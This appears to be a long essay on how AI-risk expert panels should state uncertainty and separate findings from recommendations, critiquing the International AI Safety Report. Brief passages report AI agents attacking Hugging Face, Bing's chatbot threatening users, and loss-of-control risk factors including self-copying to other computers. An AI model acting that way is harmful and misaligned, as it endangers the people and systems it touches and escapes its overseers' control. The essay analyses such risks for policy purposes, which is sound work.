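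The main argument for stating uncertainty early is that claims often turn out to be wrong. If a committee announces "10%" and revises the figure to 20% a year later, it appears to have made a mistake. If it first announced "10% (between 4% and 25%)", the new figure is within the range it gave.

AI forecasts go out of date quickly. The attack on Hugging Face came five months after the International AI Safety Report judged that agents could not yet operate alone long enough to cause a severe loss of control. The attack does not strictly contradict the report, but anyone who remembered only "agents can't work alone for long" would have reason to feel misled.

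Reporterzy.info, summarising the review by Dries and colleagues, describes experiments in which people accepted later corrections more readily if they had known from the start that the information was preliminary. The summary gives no figures, so the size of this benefit is unclear. A rough calculation shows how large it would need to be. Let c be the trust that a range costs now, q the chance that the claim later looks wrong, and L the extra trust that experts lose if they had sounded certain. The range is worth giving when

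q × L > c, or **L > c / q.**

Kerr and colleagues estimated that c, the trust a source loses by giving a range, was 0.06 points. If a claim has a one in four chance of looking wrong, giving a range preserves more trust on average as long as an overconfident mistake would lose the source more than 0.24 points. For a purely verbal admission of uncertainty, which lowered trust by 0.12 points, the threshold is 0.48. Susan Moore lost 0.55 points just for seeming too sure, before anyone had shown that the treatment didn't work. This is only a rough comparison because the studies used different questions and people, but it suggests that giving a range loses a source little trust and can prevent a larger loss.

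Experts who accept this argument may also be tempted to protect themselves with ranges too wide to be useful. A committee should choose ranges narrow enough to miss the right answer sometimes, and then publish how often they contained it.

### Warnings about AI

In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, concern about AI's present problems stayed high even after people had read dramatic warnings about its future (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Participants worried more about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about the future risks. Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, but Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make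 people less alert to present ones.

The finding does not seem to reflect sympathy for extinction warnings, since Hoes called them "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase but accepts the result, noting that any bias would have favored the opposite finding.

Report writers can therefore include a chapter on extinction without expecting readers to stop worrying about fraud or discrimination. But the experiments measured individuals' worries, and institutions have tighter limits on how many issues they can take up. If a parliamentary committee holds six hearings a year and uses them all for extinction, it has none left for biased hiring software.

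Extinction warnings may also do little to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see how the story involves them. They say that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern, and support this with a message test on 1,063 respondents. The team comes from campaigning and communications groups and asks how to mobilise the public, which is a sensible question for advocates. But an official report that chose its main findings to mobilise the public would tell readers about the risks that move them most, which may not be the largest ones.

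A committee also needs to know how people react to probabilities and expert disagreement about AI in particular. Kerr and colleagues' hospital figure, 17% with a range of 10% to 34%, is the closest match to the AI estimate of "10% (between 4% and 25%)". But doctors could count patients, whereas the AI estimate comes from judgment. Readers who learn this may trust the AI estimate less, which would be justified.

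### Trust and warranted trust

Most of these experiments measure whether people trust a number or an expert, not whether they have good reasons to. A committee could therefore keep its trust ratings high by hiding its doubts. Van der Bles and colleagues accept that people who had never thought of a statistic as uncertain may reasonably trust it less once they see a range.

Their second experiment suggests that readers are not very good at making this adjustment. Different people saw the unemployment estimate with its original range, a range half as wide or a range twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They seem to have noticed the range without being able to tell whether it was large. A committee can help by saying what the range means for a decision: "At the low end, the risk is just below the government's 5% threshold for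 testing. At the high end, it is five times the threshold."

A better experiment would show some people a well-supported estimate and others a poorly supported one, and test several wordings of each. The best wording would be the one that made people trust the well-supported estimate more than the other by the widest margin, even if average trust fell. The word "estimated" fails by this standard because readers hardly notice it. An admission of uncertainty also fails if it is worded the same way whether the doubt is slight or enormous.

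Officials may respond differently from the public. Gustafson and Rice considered only messages meant for the public, and van der Bles and colleagues recruited people through survey panels and a news site. A minister reads many reports, can call the authors and has to make a decision. Some ministers will welcome a range because it shows how much could go wrong, and others will use it as an excuse to wait. Whatever the effect on trust, "between 4% and 25%" is more useful to them than "somewhat higher or lower".

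These experiments also cannot show how trust in a real report changes over several years, because almost all of them measured trust immediately after people read one short text, usually an invented one. They are also hard to compare, since *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. The public mostly learns about an official report through headlines, hears both sides quote from it and sees the next edition change some of its conclusions. A small loss of trust might grow with each edition, or disappear as people get used to seeing ranges. Governments could find out by surveying the same group of citizens and officials before and after every edition. They would still have to separate the report's effect from that of other events, because another break-in like the attack on Hugging Face could change trust in AI experts more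 than any choice of wording.

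## Separating findings from recommendations

A minister may still ask what to do after reading a committee's estimate, its range and its members' disagreements. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel answers that question. Both follow the rule that a report should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning it should inform policy decisions without recommending any.

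### A rule from climate science

The rule comes from the IPCC, which did not have it at first. Bommasani quotes the 1988 mandate, in which the United Nations asked for a "comprehensive review and recommendations", including possible elements of a climate treaty. Several developing countries then worried that a body made up mostly of experts from rich countries would design climate policy. In 1990 governments set up a separate committee to negotiate the treaty, and the IPCC increasingly presented itself as a purely scientific body.

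Under the IPCC's governing principles, its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though authors may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. The information the IPCC provides includes options for limiting climate change (IPCC, 2010), so its authors may estimate what a carbon tax would cost and compare it with a subsidy, but they may not tell governments to adopt either. Member states applied the same rule to AI in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set out the UN panel's work.

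The rule works better for the choice between policies than for the decision to act at all. Lidskog and Sundqvist, in *Political Context*, say the IPCC characteristically speaks with a strong scientific voice on the need for climate policy but doesn't give firm political advice. But calling climate policy necessary already rules out doing nothing, and someone who would rather live with the warming than pay to limit it may disagree without getting any science wrong.

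Governments also disagree about when information becomes prescription. In 2001 IPCC authors published the "burning embers" diagram, which used colours to show how various harms grow as the planet warms. They wanted to help governments decide for themselves how much warming was dangerous. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying there was enough evidence for such a decision came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the diagram understated the danger. When governments met to approve a later version, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the diagram's dotted lines to make it look scientifically neutral.

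### Stopping at the evidence

A committee can follow the rule most strictly by publishing what it knows about a risk and saying nothing about policy. For example, it might write, "There is about a 10% chance of a $1 billion incident within five years." Governments with opposed policies can all accept such a report, and the members stay within their expertise.

The minister still has to find out how mandatory testing would change the 10%, and may ask a lobbyist. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that scientists who only hedge break a reasonable ethical principle against "passing the buck", which requires them to give the public their scientific judgment as well as a list of uncertainties. A committee that knows a good deal about testing but leaves that knowledge out of its report is passing the buck in much the same way.

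### Mapping the options

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, want experts to map the policy options and politicians to choose among them. Experts and the people affected first define the problem together. The experts then identify several policies, work out the consequences of each, including side effects, and publish the results with the assumptions and value judgments behind them. The public debates this map, and politicians choose a policy. The experts then study the policy's actual effects and correct the map.

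This goes further than Pielke's honest broker because Edenhofer and Kowarsch want experts to examine goals as well as policies. They argue that nobody can judge a goal properly before seeing what it would take to reach it, so they object to the common division of labour in which politicians set a goal and experts find the cheapest way to reach it. In their hypothetical example, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, so it taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy. Farmers respond by growing crops for fuel. That raises food prices, and clearing land for the crops releases more greenhouse gases. The government now has to add food security to its goals and may have to reconsider the 2°C target.

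An AI policy could change a government's goals in a similar way. A government might license the training of large models to prevent a loss of control, then find that only three companies can afford a licence. It would then have to decide how much concentration of power to accept in exchange for safety, a trade-off that was not part of its original goals.

The table shows what a small map for the $1 billion incident might look like. All its figures are invented.

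| Policy | Chance of an incident within five years | Other consequences | Who might prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10% | No added cost or delay | People who put growth and quick access to new models first |
| Incident reporting | 9% | Some paperwork, and better evidence within two years | People who want to learn more before restricting anyone |
| Mandatory testing | 4% | New models arrive two months later, and small companies struggle to pay | People who would accept slower progress for more safety |
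| A halt to training larger models | 1% | Medical and economic benefits arrive years later, and countries must inspect each other | People who put avoiding a catastrophe far above growth |

### What the map leaves out

*Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (Havstad and Brown, 2017) criticises the idea that experts can leave the value choices to politicians by mapping the options, because the mapping itself requires value choices. Whoever made the table above chose four policies and left out liability law. They also chose a five-year period, which makes a halt look worse if the greatest danger comes later, and decided that the evidence was good enough to print "4%". If testing turns out to achieve much less, a government that relied on that figure will have left people exposed.

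Many of the low-emission paths in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report relied on power stations that burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide, a technology that nobody had proved at the necessary scale. The report did not recommend it. Since 2015, however, it has appeared in more and more national plans, and critics say the paths made it look indispensable while leaving out more radical changes to the economy.

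Edenhofer and Kowarsch can accept most of this criticism. They never claim that a map is free of values, and they quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". They would let policymakers and other affected people help choose the options, and would include options that opposing political camps favour. Someone who thinks the AI table is unfair can then ask for a fifth row on liability law, which is an easier correction than any an opponent of a bare recommendation could propose.

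This reply works well for a missing row but less well for a doubtful number, because most readers cannot tell how the experts arrived at 4%. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on leaving value choices to decision-makers, concludes that this can work when the experts' choice of method adds little uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. According to the chapter, climate science does not meet these conditions well, and forecasts about AI policy probably meet them less well still. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found dozens of governance measures already in use, but those who run them rarely measure whether they work. An accurate map of AI policy would therefore have wide ranges and several cells marked "unknown". The minister could still use it to see which policies nobody has studied.

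### Recommending on a condition

Experts can also recommend a policy openly but make the recommendation conditional on a value the reader may not share, as in "If you prioritise X, the evidence favours Y."

The invented figures in the map allow an exact version. Testing lowers the chance of an incident from 10% to 4%, or by 6 percentage points. It is worth its cost if 0.06 times the harm of an incident is greater than that cost, which means the harm must be more than 1/0.06, or about 17, times as large. The committee could write, "If you think an incident would be more than 17 times as bad as the cost and delay of testing, the evidence favours testing over no new rules. If you think it would be less bad than that, the evidence favours no new rules." (The earlier break-even ratio for a 10% risk was 9. It was lower because that calculation treated testing as free when the danger is real, and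 as removing the whole risk.)

A halt lowers the chance of an incident by 3 percentage points more than testing does, so it is worth choosing over testing only if an incident would be more than 33 times as bad as the extra losses from the halt.

An official with the 19-to-1 ratio from earlier sections and one with a 4-to-1 ratio can now use the statement to reach different answers from the same evidence. Committee members who disagree about values can therefore all sign it.

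A drafter can misuse a conditional recommendation by choosing a condition that nobody would reject. "If you value human life, the evidence favours a halt" is in effect an ordinary recommendation, and it implies that anyone who disagrees does not value human life. Writing out the opposite condition reveals the problem, because no minister would admit to not valuing human life. The condition should describe a choice on which reasonable people differ, such as how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

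### How recommendations get into a report that disclaims them

Verbs such as "requires" and "must" can make a recommendation look like a statement of fact. The UN panel writes that there are steps to close the gaps it describes, but that each "requires sustained investment in Member State capacity". A finance ministry could fairly read this as a request for money, though the panel's summary does not compare that investment with other uses of the money. The table shows the sentence rewritten in each of the three forms.

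| Form | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Evidence only | "Most countries do not have the experts they would need to test the most capable AI models." |
| Map | "A country could train its own testers, share a testing centre with its neighbours or rely on tests by other countries. Its own testers would cost the most and give it the most independence. Foreign tests would cost the least, but might not cover its languages." |
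| Conditional recommendation | "If a government gives priority to checking AI models independently, the evidence favours training its own testers. If it would rather spend the money on clinics, the evidence favours sharing a centre or relying on foreign tests." |

The verb alone does not show whether a sentence prescribes anything. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says policymakers "must" judge how much caution to show towards ambiguous risks, which leaves the choice to them. Bengio and colleagues do prescribe something when they write that risks "must be effectively managed" if AI is to reach its full potential, but it is so vague that hardly anyone could object. Drafters should worry most about sentences specific enough to cost somebody money.

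The order of findings can also influence a reader. The key findings of the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) list well-established harms such as scams before less certain ones such as loss of control. Ordering the same findings by possible severity would put loss of control near the top, and a minister with money for one programme might then fund a different one. Both orders are reasonable, so drafters should state which one they used.

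Calling a gap in the evidence "urgent" is a recommendation about how to spend research money. Shortly before that edition appeared, OpenAI announced strong test results for a model called o3. Bengio wrote in a signed chair's note that studying what such advances mean for safety would be "an urgent priority" for AI research in the coming weeks and months. That view was sensible, but it required a judgment that this work mattered more than, say, research on bias. Because the note was signed, readers could see whose judgment it was.

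Recommendations enter most easily through forewords and press releases, whose writers have not promised to avoid them. In a foreword to the 2025 edition, British and French ministers promised to support "bold and ambitious action". An Indian minister wrote in the 2026 edition that gaps in risk management "must be addressed alongside innovation". At the launch of the UN panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait", according to UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026). In the United Nations press release, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa gave a verdict on the risks to societies, security and the human species rather than an estimate, calling them "too high".

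Politicians and co-chairs are entitled to their opinions, but far more people will see a headline quoting them than will read the disclaimer inside the report, and many will assume that 40 scientists told governments not to wait. Issuing a personal message as a separate document, as the co-chairs did, is a good way to prevent this. A press office could also introduce quotations of these opinions with "speaking personally".

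### Whether the evidence dilemma is neutral

The "evidence dilemma" is on the border between a finding and a recommendation. It includes no recommendation, and few people would dispute that AI changes faster than researchers can study it. But a drafter has to describe the downsides of acting early and of waiting, and can make either option look worse.

In 2025 Bengio wrote that early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. Described this way, acting early may waste some effort but waiting may lose a government its only chance, so most readers would prefer to act. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave a more balanced description by adding that early measures may even do harm. The UN panel's summary favours precaution the most, since it mentions only that the evidence may arrive too late. None of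 these passages mentions the patients who would lose out if an early rule delayed a useful medical system.

Describing the problem as an evidence dilemma can also favour delay, because it treats the absence of rules as normal and expects regulators to provide evidence before changing that. A drafter could just as well use the same facts to describe a dilemma for developers: "Companies that release a model before they have evidence of its safety may harm people, while companies that wait may lose customers." With this wording, the companies have to justify acting without evidence.

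Both versions also leave out two options: a government can study a risk before deciding, or adopt a rule now and repeal it if a study shows it wasn't needed. The table compares the options using the earlier costs of 1 unit for a needless rule and 19 for a missed incident. It assumes that a rule prevents the incident, a study costs 0.1 units and settles the question, half of all real incidents would happen before the study was finished, and repealing a needless rule at that point saves half its cost. The lowest expected cost in each column is in bold.

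| Choice | Risk of 4% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Never adopt a rule | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| Study first, then decide | **0.48** | 1.05 |
| Adopt a rule now, study, and repeal it if needless | 0.58 | **0.55** |

Studying first is best for the smaller risk, and a temporary rule is best for the larger one. Neither a permanent rule nor permanent inaction is best for either risk. These results depend heavily on how soon the evidence arrives and how easily a government can repeal a rule. If repeal were politically impossible, for example, the temporary rule would cost 1.00 for the larger risk, slightly more than adopting a permanent rule without paying for a study.

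A report can keep the evidence dilemma if it describes the harms of acting too early and of acting too late in similar detail, and includes estimates of how soon researchers could measure the risk and how often governments have repealed comparable rules. "Researchers could measure this within 18 months, and governments have repealed about a third of comparable rules within five years" (another invented sentence) would help a minister more than the word "dilemma".

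### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Hardly anyone opposes basing policy on evidence, but people can still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that two US administrations with sharply different views on regulation both committed federal agencies to evidence-based policy.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that the risks behind "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They feared that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They proposed that researchers classify the risks, measure how much AI adds to existing dangers, and draw up a plan matching policies to possible future conditions.

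Their article appeared during a fight over SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, thought many such calls implied that, because there was no evidence yet of catastrophic risks, governments should not address them until they knew more.

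Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a government that demands too much evidence will systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and many depend on industry funding. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches helped engineers discount warnings before it exploded on its tenth. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

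Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

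The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Later that year Bommasani's group, with some new members, acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and wrote that policymakers should not remain idle. It urged governments to take steps that would nearly all fit on Casper's list: encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and give legal protection to outside researchers.

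They still differ over who should have to prove their case, and each side has a weak point. The "high standard" that Bommasani and colleagues demand for committal policies depends on how bad a missed harm would be, and they gave no ratio that a reader could dispute. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible". That is plausible for a form but less so for an independent risk assessment that a company must complete before releasing a model, since a long enough assessment works like a temporary ban. Whatever a rule is called, a government should therefore ask how burdensome it would be and how easy it would be to repeal.

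The definition of evidence also affects when a government can act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and attempts to make systems fail as evidence, as well as observed harms. Under this definition, a government could act on a convincing laboratory test without waiting for people to be harmed.

Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta. A later version mentioned that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which. Readers needed that information because the article was a set of recommendations that could affect those companies. The group listed its members' ties when it restated its case in 2025.

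### When to recommend and who should sign

An expert committee should recommend a policy only if it has evidence about the remedy as well as the danger, has compared the policy with alternatives, and has stated the value on which the choice depends. It can then usually write a conditional recommendation, which all its members can sign because they are vouching only for the link between the condition and the policy.

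Edenhofer and Kowarsch think that negotiating a political consensus is a job for policymakers, not researchers. An unconditional recommendation, such as "governments should require testing", should therefore come from a separate policy committee or from scientists writing under their own names.

A panel that makes its own demands may also lose some independence. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad see a necessary trade-off between the authority and the autonomy of a public institution such as science. The more a panel's statements commit governments to spend money or pass laws, the more reason governments have to control who sits on it.

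The exception is an emergency in which almost everyone wants the same thing, as in Pielke's example of people sheltering from a tornado. If AI agents were shutting down hospital computers and the committee knew how to stop them, it should tell governments to do so at once, in the first sentence of a statement signed by every member.

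## How the International AI Safety Report handled these choices

The International AI Safety Report names more than 100 contributors but, according to its disclaimer, may not represent the views of any of them, any government that supported it, or even its chair, Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition states that contributors "differ on some points". The only belief it attributes to all of them is that the world needs constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI. A minister who quotes a finding from the report therefore can't claim that all its contributors agree with it.

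### Who could change the text

After the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the report. The rules for the first two editions are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The UK government said the practice of bodies such as the IPCC inspired these rules, but the rules give governments much less control than the IPCC does. IPCC member states edit the summary of each report line by line. For the AI report, each state could only nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel.

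| Group | Who chose its members | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | British government | Final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording |
| Writing group | Chair | Drafts the report |
| Senior advisers | Chair | Advise the writers |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments and international organisations | Comments on drafts and can record dissent |

A secretariat at Britain's AI Safety Institute collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final draft can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules make it hard for a government to remove a finding it dislikes. They also make the text depend heavily on the judgment of the chair, who campaigns on AI risk outside the report.

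Interviewers can help distinguish what Bengio says as a researcher from what he says as chair. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, published at the 2026 launch, labels his support for an international agreement as a researcher's view, not the chair's. But it gives no such label to his remark that slow progress in managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", and the headline is taken from that remark.

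The written procedure covered only the first two editions, but the 2026 arrangement was much the same. The chair and writers had full discretion, and the panel gave "technical feedback only". According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated panel members. The United States had a member on the panel for both earlier editions but is not on the 2026 list. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, even though they could not control the text.

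Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft then reviewed both later editions, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. Companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, and they had no vote on the text. Publishing their comments beside the writers' responses would let readers check whether a company had talked the writers out of an unwelcome finding. The interim edition's reference list discloses industry ties by marking with an asterisk anything an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors from AI companies. The 2026 edition also uses asterisks.

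### The dissent page

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), has a "Differing views" page, which only one of the panel's 32 members used. Ciarán Seoighe, of Science Foundation Ireland, thought the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Seoighe accepted that the text described the future of AI as undecided, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

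Seoighe also asked for later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the spread of information, and to include regulation as well as technical remedies. Seoighe wanted them to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before deployment, and called the absence of this subject a "significant omission".

Neither objection disputes a fact. The conclusion of the interim edition shows why the complaint about tone is hard to settle. It begins with the benefits AI could bring to education, medicine and research. It then lists mass unemployment, terrorism and loss of control among the worst outcomes, and adds that experts disagree about how likely these are. Readers will come away with different impressions depending on whether they remember the disasters or the caveat. Even a very rough likelihood for each outcome would have given them a better idea of how worried to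 be.

The same conclusion also contains a value choice that nobody dissented from. Bengio and the other contributors write that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into dealing with the risks. The principle is roughly that uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Someone who prefers to weigh expected costs against expected benefits could accept every finding in the report and still reject that sentence. The sentence is also a recommendation to spend money, although the report's rules require neutrality on policy.

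The dissent page presents Seoighe's views without a reply. It would not get full credit under the STREAM standard for company reports, which requires drafters to explain how they dealt with an objection. Neither later edition lists a page of differing views in its contents. There may have been no remaining objections, or they may appear elsewhere in the text. Adding the sentence "No panel member asked to record a differing view", if true, would settle the question.

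### Late news and outside forecasts

The 96 experts who contributed to the January 2025 edition wrote that they disagreed on questions "minor and major", the same words the interim edition had used. This disclosure is honest but not very informative, because readers can't tell which questions were major or how many experts took each side. The interim edition was more helpful when it traced disagreements about risk to different expectations of how fast AI would advance, how society would respond and how well that response would work.

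The 2025 edition includes a signed note by Bengio on OpenAI's o3 model that shows how to date a report. He gives the day the writing ended, 5 December 2024, and tells readers to consider the newer test results when they read the risk assessments. He also admits that o3 had done well on a test that "many experts, including myself" had until recently thought out of reach.

The team published another update in October 2025. According to Transformer, they argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report".

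For the 2026 edition, the Forecasting Research Institute supplied forecasts and the OECD supplied scenarios. The chapter on capabilities by 2030 has the report's clearest statements of likelihood. For example, experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of a set of undergraduate-level mathematics problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. This forecast specifies the event, the deadline and the probability, so anyone can check it later.

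The same chapter describes a pilot study on whether AI progress could speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 8%. An official who would prepare for anything above 10% would act on the first estimate but not the second. Bengio and colleagues give both estimates, which is better than averaging them, but they don't give the number of forecasters or the spread of their answers.

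The OECD's four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 have no probabilities. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or slow down, as the discovery of antibiotics did. It might also continue at its recent pace or accelerate. Depending on the scenario, AI systems in 2030 could still need detailed human help or could match people at most mental work. The report calls all four scenarios "plausible" and says there is little consensus on which is most likely, so readers may assume that each has a 25% chance. The report could have included the estimates of 8% and 20% beside the accelerating scenario, with a warning that they are for a similar but not identical event.

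### Narrowing the scope

Bengio and colleagues made a value choice when they limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", and they disclosed it well. They explain the choice in the foreword, define the term and list the subjects they dropped in a footnote. They also warn that including a risk does not mean it is likely, severe or in need of a policy.

The narrower scope reversed some earlier plans. In 2024, Bengio wanted the next report to say more about AI's effect on the environment and about the "AI divide", the unequal access to AI and its benefits around the world. The 2025 report had sections on both subjects and on market concentration, but the 2026 report has no separate section on any of the three. Yet at the 2026 launch, Bengio told Transformer that the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians gets less attention than it deserves.

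The stated reason, that scientific understanding is weakest at the frontier, doesn't fully explain which subjects the report kept. Bengio and colleagues kept a section on fraud and deepfakes, which people can make with free tools and no technical skill. They write in the introduction that there is robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media. It is hard to see how the stated reason justifies including deepfake pornography but excluding biased hiring software.

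Deepfakes may still deserve the space. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. But this argument is based on the harm people suffer, and it could also bring bias back into the report.

### How the 2026 edition words three risks

The interim edition's glossary defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The 2026 edition's sections on loss of control, biological weapons and jobs rarely give the probability.

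| | Loss of control | Biological weapons | Labour markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Expert opinion "varies greatly", with no figure | No figure for an attack | AI "will likely" automate many tasks, with no figure for job losses |
| Confidence | Evidence gaps described, no rating | Weak studies identified, no rating | Mixed results described, no rating |
| Disagreement | Opposing views and their causes, no count | Opposing views on remaining barriers, no count | Economists' views and the assumptions behind them, no count |
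| Value choice stated | Leaving out gradual over-reliance on AI | Weighing safety against useful research | Weighing productivity against harm to workers |
| Value choice left unstated | How likely is likely enough to deserve attention | How much help to a novice counts as "meaningful" | How many lost jobs a gain in productivity is worth |

Neither these sections nor the chapter on capabilities ties words such as "likely" to a fixed range of percentages. A table on cyberattacks comes closest to calibrated language. It describes AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to online influence operations. The International AI Safety Report gives reasons for each term, but a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 85%.

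The International AI Safety Report contrasts experts who dismiss loss-of-control scenarios with others who consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". That phrase combines a likelihood, a severity and a judgment that the scenarios merit attention, and someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could agree with it as easily as someone who puts it at 30%. The report doesn't give the number of experts on each side, though Grace and colleagues had already surveyed thousands of researchers on a closely related question. Two contributors to the report, Narayanan and Kapoor, have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. The section could have included the range of estimates along with that objection.

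The International AI Safety Report explains why experts disagree much better than it measures how much they disagree. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. A government can use this explanation to decide what research to fund.

The biological section gives many numbers, but not the probability of an attack. One model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. One study judged that 23% of the best biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers struggle to turn such results into estimates of risk, because laws and treaties restrict the necessary experiments, governments keep much of the data secret, and publishing the results could help an attacker.

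The International AI Safety Report describes the quality of individual studies carefully. It notes that earlier experiments on whether AI helps people with weapons work found little or no effect, but were small, may have used unrepresentative participants and soon went out of date. A newer experiment found that AI gave substantial help with harmless tasks that resemble parts of weapons work. The text does not name the source of this finding, but its reference number is the same as the one for Anthropic's findings on its own model, Claude Opus 4. The report should have named the source in the text so that readers didn't have to match reference numbers to identify it.

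The report's overall judgment is less consistent. In a heading, it calls the evidence that AI helps in practice "mixed". Elsewhere it reports that some experts think AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than the internet alone does, and it later suggests that AI can give "substantially more" assistance. Each phrase has some support, but a minister needs one judgment with a confidence level.

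The burden of proof has also moved since 2024. The interim edition found "no strong evidence" that existing AI systems posed this risk, while the prominent finding in 2026 was that companies "could not rule out" that their models could give novices meaningful help. AI had improved in between, so some change was reasonable. The 2026 edition also reports, in a box on company decisions, that Anthropic had found no definitive evidence that its model had crossed the danger threshold.

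The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement best in its section on labour. Some economists expect AI to have modest effects on overall employment, while others argue that wages and employment would fall sharply if AI came to outperform people at nearly all tasks. These positions are compatible because the second is conditional. The report makes this clear by tracing much of the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

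The International AI Safety Report also presents mixed evidence on how AI affects work. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. On one freelance website, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine learning programmers.

About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with some of the work. The figure is easy to misuse because an exposed worker might lose a job or get a pay rise. A summary that quotes it should define "exposed" in the same sentence.

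### What "current systems" meant

The 2026 summary briefly dismisses present-day loss of control: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". On 16 July, five months after publication, Hugging Face announced the attack that OpenAI soon traced to its own agents (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The attack did not meet the report's strict definition of loss of control, but it made the finding look out of date.

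*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a September press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In it, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it has an unintended goal, is able to pursue that goal and works somewhere that lets it do so. He said that all three conditions had come together that summer. They closely match the three factors in the February report, which had judged the capabilities insufficient. The two judgments are compatible, because the press release concerned newer agents and the UN panel defines loss of control more loosely, but few ministers are likely to notice either difference.

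Readers can't tell from the word "current" how old the evidence was. The International AI Safety Report considered research published before December 2025, so its evidence was already more than seven months old when the attack became public. Some of it was older. According to the report, current models cannot reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to other computers, but the accompanying chart shows results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Another chart dates GPT-4o to May 2024, 21 months before the report was published. The report also estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown eightfold in those 21 months.

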